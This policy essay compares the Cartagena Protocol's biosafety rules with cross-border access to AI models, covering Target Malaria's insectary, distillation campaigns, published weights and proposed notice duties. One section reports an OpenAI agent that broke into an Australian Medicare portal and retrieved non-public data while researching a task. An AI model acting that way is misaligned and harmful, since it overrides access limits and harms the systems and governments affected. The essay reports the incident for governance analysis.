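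Mackenzie and colleagues are probably right that AIA applies in the second case, but this is less certain. Article 7(1) requires AIA only for organisms intended for introduction into the environment, and nobody intends to introduce this bacterium. The university could therefore argue that it needs no agreement, whatever the state of the laboratory. But then the words about the importer's standards would have no effect, because Article 7 would already exempt every organism that stays indoors, and lawyers usually avoid readings that make part of a treaty pointless. Kenya can avoid the argument by requiring a permit under its own law, since Article 6(2) preserves its right to assess the risk of any LMO before import.

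### An importer without standards

Some countries have no standards for contained use. The exemption could then be read as unavailable, because a laboratory cannot comply with standards that do not exist, or as applying, because the laboratory breaks no standard. Article 6(2) gives the importing country a right to set standards but does not require it to, so an exporter could argue that a country that sets none has accepted that the exemption applies.

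The first reading fits the words better, since use "in accordance with the standards" implies that standards exist. It also protects countries that have not yet written a biosafety law, but it can delay their own scientists' work. A university there might wait 270 days for a harmless laboratory yeast, or much longer if the authority never answers, because the treaty does not treat silence as consent. Under the second reading, the yeast could arrive at once, but its use would still have to meet the treaty's definition of containment.

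A government can settle the question with a short regulation, for example by adopting published laboratory guidelines as its national standard. Exporters then need to find that regulation. The Parties' 2016 decision on posting transit laws, which InforMEA reproduces, also covers contained-use laws and guidelines. In it, the Parties noted that governments had posted few final decisions on transit or contained use on the Biosafety Clearing-House.

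### What "effectively limit" requires

Article 3(b) defines contained use as work with LMOs inside a facility or other physical structure. Specific measures must control the organisms and "effectively limit their contact with, and their impact on, the external environment".

The measures only have to limit contact, not eliminate it, which is realistic because no laboratory can promise that nothing will get out. They must do so "effectively", so the result matters more than the paperwork, and a laboratory with a valid certificate but a torn window screen may not qualify. But the definition doesn't specify how many escapes are too many.

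The measures must also limit contact and impact. Mackenzie and colleagues treat limited impact as a result of limited contact, as in an ordinary laboratory. On that view, an organism that would do little harm outdoors does not count as contained for that reason alone. A sterile modified fish in a public lake would not be contained, even if its impact is small, because nothing limits its contact with the lake.

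Negotiators argued about whether the barriers had to be physical or could be chemical or biological instead. Disinfectant in a drain is a chemical barrier, while a biological barrier is a property of the organism itself, such as a bacterium's dependence on a nutrient available only in the laboratory. The final text requires a physical structure but does not require the structure itself to stop the organism. A scientist could therefore argue that a flimsy building is enough for a bacterium that would die outside it.

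That argument depends on how reliable the biological barrier is. If one cell in 100 million mutates and regains the ability to make the missing nutrient, a flask of 10 billion cells contains about a hundred that could survive without it. Walls and filters fail too, but usually not for the same reason, so combining physical and biological barriers is safer than using either alone. Mackenzie and colleagues conclude that the barriers must above all be effective, and that the definition leaves national law some flexibility about which type to require.

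### Norway, Switzerland and the Philippines

The three national definitions that Mackenzie and colleagues reproduce, as they stood in 2002, all require physical barriers. Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 requires a closed system with physical barriers, "either alone or together with chemical and/or biological barriers", to limit contact with people and the environment. Switzerland's 1999 ordinance also accepts physical barriers alone or in combination, but it refers to measures that "limit or prevent" contact and does not mention a closed system. In both countries, a bacterium that would die outdoors would still need a physical barrier around it to count as being in contained use.

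The Philippine order of April 2002, on modified plants and plant products, defines contained use more narrowly than Norway and Switzerland do. Its definition covers only research and development in a physical containment facility that the national biosafety committee has inspected and approved. If a company grew modified tobacco in sealed chambers to extract a protein for sale, the Norwegian and Swiss definitions could cover this, but the Philippine one could not, because the company would be producing goods. Even a well-sealed research laboratory would fall outside the Philippine definition until the committee had inspected and approved it.

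The Philippine approach helps customs officers, who can check a list of approved buildings much more easily than they can judge whether a barrier is effective. Its weakness is that the definition requires only that the facility be "intended to limit" contact, so a lot depends on the inspection.

An importing country can use its standards to narrow the exemption in this way, but it cannot widen the exemption by declaring an open field to be contained, because the use must meet the treaty's definition as well as the national standards.

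### Containment graded by risk

EU law grades containment by risk, because a single standard strict enough for a dangerous virus would be too strict for baker's yeast. The user first assesses the risk to health and the environment, then assigns the work to one of four classes. The class determines how strict the containment must be and whether the user needs permission. Mackenzie and colleagues describe this system under Directive 90/219/EEC, and its replacement, Directive 2009/41/EC, keeps the same four classes.

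| Class | Risk | Containment | Before the work starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Level 1 | Notify the authority when first using the premises; after that, keep a record of each assessment |
| 2 | Low | Level 2 | Notify and wait 45 days unless the authority objects; start at once if the premises already qualify for this class |
| 3 | Moderate | Level 3 | Obtain written consent, within 90 days, or 45 if the premises already qualify |
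| 4 | High | Level 4 | The same as for class 3 |

For example, a level 4 laboratory must have an airlock, but a level 1 laboratory doesn't need one. A user who is unsure which of two classes applies must normally take the stricter measures. The authority checks the classification, the containment measures, and the plans for waste and emergencies.

Suppose a laboratory in the EU imports a class 3 virus from Kenya. The Kenyan sender does not need AIA, but the laboratory cannot start work until its national authority has consented in writing. The laboratory, not the exporter, applies for this consent, and officials examine the building as well as the virus. This is sensible because officials can inspect a laboratory in their own country but can do little to check an exporter's promises. The main weakness is that the laboratory makes the first assessment of the class and has an interest in a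 low one.

The directive covers only micro-organisms, a category that includes viruses and cells in culture. It leaves the containment of modified mosquitoes, fish or crops to the law of each member state.

### The papers in the box

A modified bacterium being flown to a laboratory is not yet in contained use, because it hasn't reached the laboratory's barriers. Article 18 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2021) therefore still applies to the shipment. Article 18(2)(b) requires documents that identify the LMOs, give any safety requirements, and include the recipient's name and address.

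At their first meeting, in 2004, the Parties added in decision BS-I/6 that the shipping documents should identify the organisms as "destined for contained use" and give their common and scientific names. If the organisms need no special handling, the documents should state that too. Risk class, modified traits and unique identifiers are needed only where appropriate. An ordinary commercial invoice can carry all of this information.

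The recipient's address is probably the most useful item in the shipping documents, because the exemption depends on where the organism is going. A customs officer can use it to ask the biosafety authority whether the laboratory has approval. But Article 18(2)(b) does not require the sender to show that the laboratory meets the importer's standards. Many governments had also been slow to implement the rule. A Convention on Biological Diversity paper for the Parties' 2012 meeting reported that 61 of 143 responding Parties (43%) had taken measures to require these documents.

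### Greenhouses, tanks and cages

A greenhouse is a physical structure, but its vents may let out pollen and let in bees. Norway's act treats the use of modified organisms in greenhouses, aquaculture facilities and animal housing as deliberate release, unless the authorities have approved the facility for contained use as part of an approved laboratory or other installation. A 1998 Colombian resolution lists greenhouses alongside laboratories as places of confinement. The same modified tomato plant could therefore need a release permit in Norway but not in Colombia. Under the treaty, a greenhouse with fine screens, filtered drains and a double door could qualify as contained use, but one with open roof panels in summer could not, at least while the plants are flowering.

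Fish in outdoor tanks are a harder case. The walls normally keep the fish in, but a flood can carry them over the edge, and a bird can drop a live fish into a stream. The owner might stock only sterile fish as an additional barrier, but sterilisation seldom works on every fish. If it works on 99% of a stock of 10,000, 100 can still breed. The tank and sterility together might effectively limit the fish's contact with the outside environment in an arid region far from any river, but probably not on a flood plain.

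A field cage works as a barrier only if its mesh suits the organism. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers exposed mosquitoes to a fungus modified to make a spider toxin, in enclosures in the village of Soumousso in Burkina Faso. GMWatch's *Illegal experiments in Burkina Faso?* (2020) reports objections from two campaign groups, Third World Network and the African Centre for Biodiversity. They argue that only mosquito netting surrounded the enclosures, that the work did not meet the containment requirements of the country's biosafety law, and that it was really an open release.

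The campaigners oppose the technology and may have left other precautions out of their account. Their central point is still good, because netting that stops a mosquito does not stop a fungal spore, which is hundreds of times smaller. The same cage could contain modified mosquitoes reasonably well, though a storm or a careless visitor could open it in a way they could not open a brick building.

Even one escape could be serious if the animal carries a gene drive, a genetic mechanism that passes a gene to most or all of its offspring instead of about half. Suppose one mosquito escapes into a stable wild population, where each pair leaves two surviving offspring on average. If it carried an ordinary gene, about one mosquito in each later generation would have that gene. If it carried a drive that reached every offspring, two mosquitoes would have the gene in the next generation, four in the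 one after that, and about a thousand after ten generations. This assumes that the gene does not weaken its carriers and that the first mosquito survives to mate, which many escaped mosquitoes would not.

Article 6(2) makes no exception for gene drives. A laboratory can import gene-drive insects without AIA if it meets the importing country's standards, even if those standards were written for harmless strains. The definition of contained use offers some help, because a measure that tolerates a few escapes might effectively limit the impact of an ordinary strain but not of a gene drive. Neighbouring countries have less protection. If the insects escaped across a border, Article 17 could entitle the neighbours to notification and consultation, but they would have had no say in the import.

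### The insectary in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research consortium that hopes to reduce malaria by modifying the mosquitoes that carry it, imported modified mosquitoes into Burkina Faso for contained use and later released the same strain. *Preparing an Insectary in Burkina Faso to Support Research in Genetic Technologies* (Guissou, Quinlan and colleagues, 2022) is the project's own account. The consortium's partner, the health research institute IRSS, converted an unused building in Bobo-Dioulasso into an insectary. The strain had no gene drive, and its modified males were sterile. The team chose it partly to practise before working with riskier strains.

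The institute followed the Arthropod Containment Guidelines, an American reference for laboratories that keep insects and similar animals. The guidelines consider the lowest containment level adequate for native mosquitoes free of disease, and recommend level 2 for modified mosquitoes not yet approved for release. The building had sealed windows, screened ventilation ducts, filtered drains and a double-door entrance with a biometric lock. Light traps caught any mosquito that left its cage, and staff sterilised solid waste before burning it. If mosquitoes escaped from the building, the institute planned to spray the outside walls and nearby resting places with insecticide.

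Article 6(2) exempted the import from AIA, but Burkina Faso's law required two approvals. In 2015, the institute applied to the National Biosafety Agency (ANB) for permission to do the studies, and the agency granted it on 12 April 2016. After a separate application, the research ministry approved the import on 21 October. Both approvals covered only this laboratory, and the import approval also specified a research protocol and a period. Before the import, the team tested the delivery route with unmodified mosquitoes. The modified eggs arrived on 3 November, accompanied by ANB inspectors.

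The African Centre for Biodiversity says in a briefing that the mosquitoes came from Imperial College London. Guissou and colleagues say that researchers at Imperial developed the strain, but the eggs came from Italy, where another team maintained it. The title of the import approval also names Italy, so Guissou and colleagues are almost certainly right.

The next step was to release some of the mosquitoes, which the ANB reportedly approved in September 2018, according to GMWatch's *Release of risky GM mosquitoes in Burkina Faso highly unethical* (2018). Campaigners objected that the release would do nothing against malaria, as Target Malaria acknowledged, and that a few modified females, which bite, might be released by mistake. They also said that nobody except Target Malaria had published an environmental risk assessment, and that the only public consultation was the project's own engagement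 work. Guissou and colleagues, however, cite what they call an independent risk assessment of the strain and describe extensive work with local communities. A consultation run by the applicant is still weaker than one run by the authority that makes the decision.

The release took place on 1 July 2019, according to the project team's article on Springer Nature Communities, *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. The mosquitoes came from the insectary. The institute ended its colony of the strain later that year and informed the ANB.

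### Why the release did not trigger AIA

AIA depends on both a border crossing and an intended introduction into the environment, and neither the import nor the release combined the two.

| Event | Crosses a border | Intended for introduction | AIA under the Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs arrive for the insectary, November 2016 | Yes | No | No |
| Mosquitoes leave the insectary for release, July 2019 | No | Yes | No |
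| Mosquitoes sent directly from Italy for release (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mosquitoes released in 2019 were descended from the imported eggs and had never crossed a border. The team had crossbred the strain with local mosquitoes for generations. The released mosquitoes were still LMOs, but there was no exporter to give notice and no shipment to approve.

One could object that the import was the first stage of a release, since the consortium had always planned to move to the field if the laboratory results were good. Mackenzie and colleagues give this objection some support. They note that an exporter has no duty to ensure that the organism stays contained, and think an importer may be justified in requiring AIA before the first import if a later release is possible or likely.

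But a 2016 decision on release would have come before the laboratory studies meant to inform it. Waiting leads to a better decision, as long as national law guarantees that one will be made. Otherwise, a laboratory could import an organism under the exemption, breed it and release it without breaching any procedure in the Protocol.

A few general duties would still apply besides the Article 2(2) duty to prevent or reduce risks. Article 16 requires the Party to try to ensure that an LMO has been observed for a suitable period before its intended use, and Article 23 requires governments to consult the public, in line with national law, when they make decisions about LMOs. Under Article 20, the Party must post its final release decisions on the Clearing-House. None of these provisions requires the laboratory to apply for a decision or sets a deadline for making one.

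National law therefore has to supply the missing step, most directly by treating any departure from containment as a new activity that needs its own permit. Norway's act does this by counting the routine release of organisms from contained use, and the disposal of waste that contains living ones, as deliberate release. The law also needs to require an environmental risk assessment, since one made for a sealed building will cover few of the risks to a village. Inspectors also have to be able to find out whether a laboratory has released something without a permit.

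Burkina Faso had such a system, and Target Malaria used it again in 2025 for a different strain, also without a gene drive, whose males produce almost only male offspring. Target Malaria (2025) lists a release permit from the ANB, dated 11 July, and a favourable decision from the national environmental assessment agency, dated 15 July. A health research ethics committee and the communities at the field sites also agreed. On 11 August the team released the males in the village of Souroukoudingan. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, puts their number at about 16,000.

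A week later, on 18 August, the authorities told the team to suspend all work. That same day they sealed the facilities that held modified mosquitoes, according to the ministry's statement in APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025), and planned to destroy the remaining samples. On 22 August the research ministry, which supervises the ANB, announced that it had ended the whole project, six weeks after the agency issued its permit.

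Article 12 requires a government to give reasons for changing a decision, but only if the decision was on a movement across borders. The July permits authorised a release inside the country, so the Protocol did not require the government to explain the change. It would have done so if the mosquitoes had entered the country directly for release under AIA.

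## Access through an API: processed product, grain or contained organism

Target Malaria had to bring living mosquito eggs into Burkina Faso before anyone there could work with them. People can use an AI model without importing it. A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control. A customer in Kenya might send a question to a server in the United States and get an answer back through an application programming interface (API). Chatbot websites and apps work similarly.

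No published work seems to compare the Protocol's exemptions with the ways people in one country reach a model in another. ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, asks instead whether organisms designed with AI undermine the Protocol's biosafety rules. Writers on AI governance have mostly drawn on other institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists proposals modelled on civil aviation, climate science, particle physics, finance and arms control, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws lessons from climate and trade agreements, among others. Villalobos and Maas (2024) pointed out in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that very few proposals discuss the design of an AI treaty. Applying the Protocol's tests to AI is therefore a thought experiment rather than an existing proposal.

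### Four tests

The provisions in the Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000) suggest four questions to ask about any form of access:

1. Does something that people can copy and run cross the border? The Protocol covers only organisms that can transfer or replicate genetic material.
2. Who controls it afterwards? The exemption for contained use depends on barriers that meet the importing country's standards.
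3. Can anyone withdraw it? Article 25 lets a Party affected by an illegal movement ask the Party of origin to take the organism back or destroy it at its own expense. This only works if somebody can still find the organism.
4. Does the receiving state learn of it? AIA, Article 11, the cargo documents and Article 17 all give governments information, but at different times.

The table compares API access with three things that never need AIA or can avoid it.

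| Question | Soybean oil | Insects in a laboratory | Grain | API access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does something that people can copy and run cross the border? | No | Yes, they can breed | Yes, it can grow | No, only the model's outputs |
| Who controls it afterwards? | The buyer | The laboratory, under the importing country's standards | Each buyer in turn | The provider controls the model; the user controls the outputs |
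| Can anyone withdraw it? | Yes, until people use it | Yes, by destroying the colony | Not reliably, once farmers plant it | The provider can end access but cannot recall outputs |
| Does the receiving state learn of it? | Not through an import procedure | From the shipping documents and any permit | From the Clearing-House and the cargo documents | Only if a national law requires notice or somebody tells it |

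### Outputs as a processed product

If only answers cross the border, API access resembles trade in soybean oil. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a 500-word answer of three kilobytes is roughly 300 million times smaller. Nobody can run the model from that answer, just as nobody can grow a soybean from oil. By this analogy, API access would need no import procedure.

The Protocol has no import procedure for oil because oil cannot reproduce, but a model's outputs can do harm without reproducing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that never held the weights of Claude, Anthropic's model, but used it to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked with at least 25,000 people, while the studio advertised the service as fully human.

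The comparison with oil therefore holds for copying but is misleading about harm. A government that cares mainly about fraud or cyberattacks has little reason to exempt a service just because the weights stay abroad.

### Weights behind a foreign barrier

API access also resembles contained use, because a data centre is a physical facility, and guards, passwords and encryption can keep the weights inside. But contained use requires limits on both contact with the outside world and impact on it, and whether an API meets that condition depends on whether the organism is compared to the file of weights or to the running model. A well-guarded file has almost no contact with the outside world, while a running model's contact is limited only by how much access the provider can sell. The running model is the better comparison, because the weights do nothing until somebody runs them.

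Providers try to limit the model's impact by training it to refuse some requests, using filters to block others, and closing the accounts of people who misuse it. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but users there can get around the restriction. In one 30-day period, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the count is better evidence of how easily users evade the restriction than of how much harm they did.

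The requirement to meet the importing country's standards is a bigger problem for the comparison. Burkina Faso could vet Target Malaria's insectary because the building was on its territory. With API access, the facility is in the provider's country, such as the United States. The provider and its government set the standards, and a Kenyan official has no right to inspect the server.

Kenya could still set conditions for serving customers in Kenya, such as independent safety tests, and block providers that don't meet them. Such a law would be reasonable, but it would work like a condition on imports. The exemption for contained use depends on the importing state having power over the building, and Kenya would not have that power.

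### Outputs that can grow another model

Most people use a model's answers the way mills use grain. They read a summary or run a piece of code and do nothing further with it. But a developer can also use the answers to train another model, which then acquires some of the first model's abilities. This practice, called distillation, is the closest AI equivalent to planting imported maize.

Distillation is also an ordinary technique that developers often use to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's cheap R1 model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the charge in a letter to a US congressional committee on 12 February 2026. The letter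 described "ongoing efforts to free-ride", according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made a similar accusation, alleging that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026), Anthropic sent a letter to two senators on 10 June accusing people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory of generating another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

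In September Anthropic published larger figures. The daily averages in the table are Anthropic's totals divided by the length of each period, on the assumption that Alibaba and Moonshot were active throughout the three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic alleges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
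| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The totals are a poor guide to how intensive each campaign was. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges also overlap in time with the 28.8 million in the June letter, so the two figures can't simply be added.

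On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy for developing AI.

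The Chinese government rejects the claims and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Bénin Web TV (2026) pointed out that no court had established the September accusations. Critics note that American developers face accusations of training their models on other people's work without permission.

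Anthropic is best placed to count the traffic on its own servers, but outsiders cannot easily check how it linked that traffic to particular companies. Those companies are its competitors, and Semafor notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions. The US government is also China's rival, so its advisory is not a neutral check. Still, two companies and three agencies have made similar accusations, and large-scale distillation probably took place. It is less certain how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation, because the number of exchanges does not measure how much was transferred.

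### How distillation differs from planting

Unlike a maize kernel, which can grow into a plant, a single answer from a model is not enough to produce another model. Somebody who asked Claude 20 questions a day would need more than 20,000 years to ask 151 million. A provider can therefore look for unusual volume, but a grain exporter cannot do the same once its maize is in a village shop.

Heavy use is harder to spot when a company spreads it over many accounts. By the figures in the June letter, the average account made only about 26 exchanges a day, roughly what a busy programmer might make. A provider has to link the accounts to see the pattern. According to Anthropic, some laboratories also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, so they may never open an account.

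A modified plant passes its genes to its offspring, but a distilled model has its own weights and acquires only some of the original's behaviour. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over, and that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or cyberattacks even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, the new model could be more dangerous than the original in some users' hands, although it is less capable overall.

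Requiring the importing state's consent would do little about any of this. In Mexico, the government wants to keep modified maize out of fields, and farmers plant it anyway. In the distillation dispute, the exporting side objects, while the country where the new model appears may welcome it. If China had a right of consent over American AI services, it would have no obvious reason to use that right against distillation by its own companies. The American government could restrict exports, but that is a different instrument from AIA. Other countries that later receive the distilled model also have an interest, especially if its developer publishes the weights.

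### Agents that act in other countries

The Protocol's exemptions assume that an organism can do harm only if it enters the environment. AI agents undermine the equivalent assumption about models. An agent is a model that carries out a task by operating websites and other software, often with little supervision. It can act on a computer in a country that has not received its weights and where it has no customers.

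In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The article draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

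| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
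| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been informed | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

An earlier government account gave the date as 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States. The damage seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor", and reports OpenAI's statement that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more troubled by the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed that OpenAI had taken until 10 September to notify the government.

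An import procedure like AIA could not have prevented the breach. The agent was an internal OpenAI system that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and nobody was supplying it to Australia. Even if Australia had blocked every OpenAI product, the agent could still have reached the same portal.

An agent that a company does sell through an API could cause the same problem. A customer in Brazil might give a task to an agent running on American servers, and the agent might break into a website in Australia. As the receiving state, Brazil could refuse the service, but Australia would bear the harm and have no say. The Protocol's consent procedure protects the country where the shipment arrives, but an agent can also act in other countries.

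One can reply that human hackers also work across borders, and no country requires consent before foreigners use the internet. Countries usually respond with criminal law and better security. A provider can also shut down an agent within minutes of noticing a breach, whereas nobody can call back an escaped mosquito. But OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to notice the breach, which it found in a review of billions of past runs. It began that review after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

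Article 17, on unintentional movements, is closer to what Australia needed, since it requires a Party to notify affected states "as soon as" it knows of the release. OpenAI's email covered some of what such a notice should contain and offered a briefing. If this duty to notify had applied to OpenAI, Australia would have heard at least 29 days earlier.

Article 17 would need two changes. It places the duty to report on governments, so the American authorities would have had nothing to report until OpenAI told them. It also applies only to significant harm, which might exclude a breach with a minor impact. A rule for AI agents could require companies to report any unauthorised access to a foreign government's systems, however small the damage.

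Article 17 also requires every Party to name a contact point for such warnings. OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. A contact point would have shortened that delay, but OpenAI was responsible for most of the 83 days before the email.

### A public notice after launch

The procedure for grain may suit API access better than AIA does. An equivalent of Article 11 for AI would require a public notice within fifteen days of a model's launch in its home country, and let every other country decide under its own law how to respond. Most of Annex II, which lists what a grain notice must contain, could be adapted to AI fairly easily.

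| Notice about a crop | Notice about an AI model |
|---|---|
| Applicant and responsible authority | Developer, and the regulator if there is one |
| Name and unique identifier | Name and exact version |
| Parent and donor organisms | Any model it started from, and any whose outputs the developer used in training |
| Genetic change, technique and resulting traits | How the developer trained it and what it can do |
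| Approved uses | Permitted uses, including whether it can act as an agent |
| Risk assessment report | Results of safety tests |
| Advice on safe handling and emergencies | Safeguards, and a contact for incidents |

The entry on parents and donors would make developers disclose any distillation, whether or not they had permission for it. Developers would probably resist this, along with any detailed account of their training methods. Article 21 of the Protocol offers a compromise, which is to let a notifier request confidentiality for information other than its name and address, a general description of the organism, the emergency plans and a summary of the risk assessment.

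If a country lets companies launch AI models without approval, there is no government decision to start the fifteen days. The period would have to start at launch, and the company would have to post the information, which would at least avoid relying on a ministry to remember to do it.

The 270-day assessment that a developing country can declare under Article 11(6) would work badly for AI. Anthropic's September report covers misuse over a period of about that length, December 2025 to August 2026, and mentions versions 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 of Claude's Opus model. A government that took the full 270 days could end up ruling on a version that few people still used.

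However, waiting for a government's decision before allowing access matters less for an API than for grain. Maize may already be growing in fields by the time a government decides against it, but a provider can end access to a model at any time. Letting people use the service while officials assess it is therefore a more reasonable default than letting a ship unload grain before a decision. The main exceptions are harms that ending access cannot undo, such as a successful cyberattack or the loss of confidential data.

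### Countries that have blocked a service

Italy has already used national law in roughly the way Article 11 allows. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. The company restored access on 28 April, after giving users more information about their data and a way to object to its use in training.

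On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, the same authority issued an order against the company's chatbot. DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In February South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended, but people who already had it could keep using it. The regulator let downloads resume in April.

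A fifteen-day notice would have added little in these cases. ChatGPT had been available and widely known for four months when Italy acted against it. The order against DeepSeek came ten days after R1's release, so a notice sent on the last permitted day would have arrived after the block. Public notices would be more useful for services with less press coverage and for governments without staff to follow the industry.

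Italy could act quickly because it had a privacy law and an authority to enforce it. Neither order followed a general assessment of what the model could do. A privacy law would also be a weak basis for blocking a service on the grounds that the service helped people write malicious software. A country that wanted to act on such risks would need a broader law, just as a country with only plant quarantine rules may struggle to restrict modified grain.

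Users can also get around blocks. Anthropic's restrictions on users in China have not kept them out, because resellers pass their requests through accounts that appear to be elsewhere. A national block would face similar workarounds. It would still stop most casual users, which may be enough if the concern is children's privacy, but it would do much less against determined criminals.

Officials may not know which model they are blocking. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. If a government had approved Kimi and refused Claude, its residents could still have received Claude's answers. An importer whose cargo invoice lists twelve possible varieties of maize at least knows that the variety is uncertain, but if Anthropic is right, neither Moonshot's customers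 nor their governments would have had any such warning. A notice naming the exact model would help only if the company also had to disclose when another model answered instead.

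## Weights released to the public or hosted abroad

Moonshot also publishes the weights of many of its Kimi models, so people can use them without dealing with the company. A hospital in Kenya could download the weights, run the model on its own computers and keep running it even if Moonshot closed down. The download would bring the model itself into Kenya, whereas an API would bring in only its answers.

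### Publication as introduction into the environment

Publishing weights is the closest AI equivalent to shipping seed for sowing, which requires AIA. Anyone with viable seed or a copy of the weights can multiply it without further help from the supplier, though copying a file is much faster. Anyone with the weights can also alter the model, so the version in use a year later may behave differently from the one officials tested.

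Nobody can take back published weights, because even if the developer deletes the file from its own website, other people still have copies and can post them again. A request under Article 25 to take back or destroy an illegal shipment would therefore fail. An order like the one the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic on 12 June 2026 would also achieve little. The order required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

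Publication also reaches every country at once. A shipment of seed has a destination, so the exporter knows which government to ask, whereas a developer that posts weights online would have to ask all of them. If any one of the Protocol's 173 member states could block publication everywhere, the chance of approval would be about 18%, even if each government decided independently and was 99% likely to agree. If a refusal applied only inside the refusing country, publication could go ahead, but people there could still download the file from a server abroad.

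A government that refused a model could still stop its ministries, banks and cloud companies from using it, much as Mexico bans the planting of maize that it lets in as grain. To act in time, it would have to hear about the model before publication. A notice fifteen days after launch may be enough for an API, but would be too late for published weights.

Some preparation before release already happens voluntarily. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026.

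### Where weights differ from seed

Unlike a maize kernel, which can grow unaided if it falls on damp soil, a file of weights does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable computers and runs it. It therefore spreads only through people's decisions, which the law can influence.

The largest models also need a lot of hardware. A model with two trillion weights of one byte each, for example, would take up two terabytes. It would take fifteen of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious candidate, because governments can keep track of them more easily than files.

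The need for a data centre delays the spread of a given ability but does not prevent it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (August 2025) reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of a given date within a year or less.

The harm can also occur far from the computer that runs the model. Ding and Anderson report that, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. If the hackers ran the model outside those countries, refusing the weights would not have protected them.

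### How far published models lag behind

The most capable models are still closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. A government can use the lag between closed and published models to estimate how long it has before an ability it sees in a closed model becomes available without controls.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used an index that combines the results of many tests to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed model.

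The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and that companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* also finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

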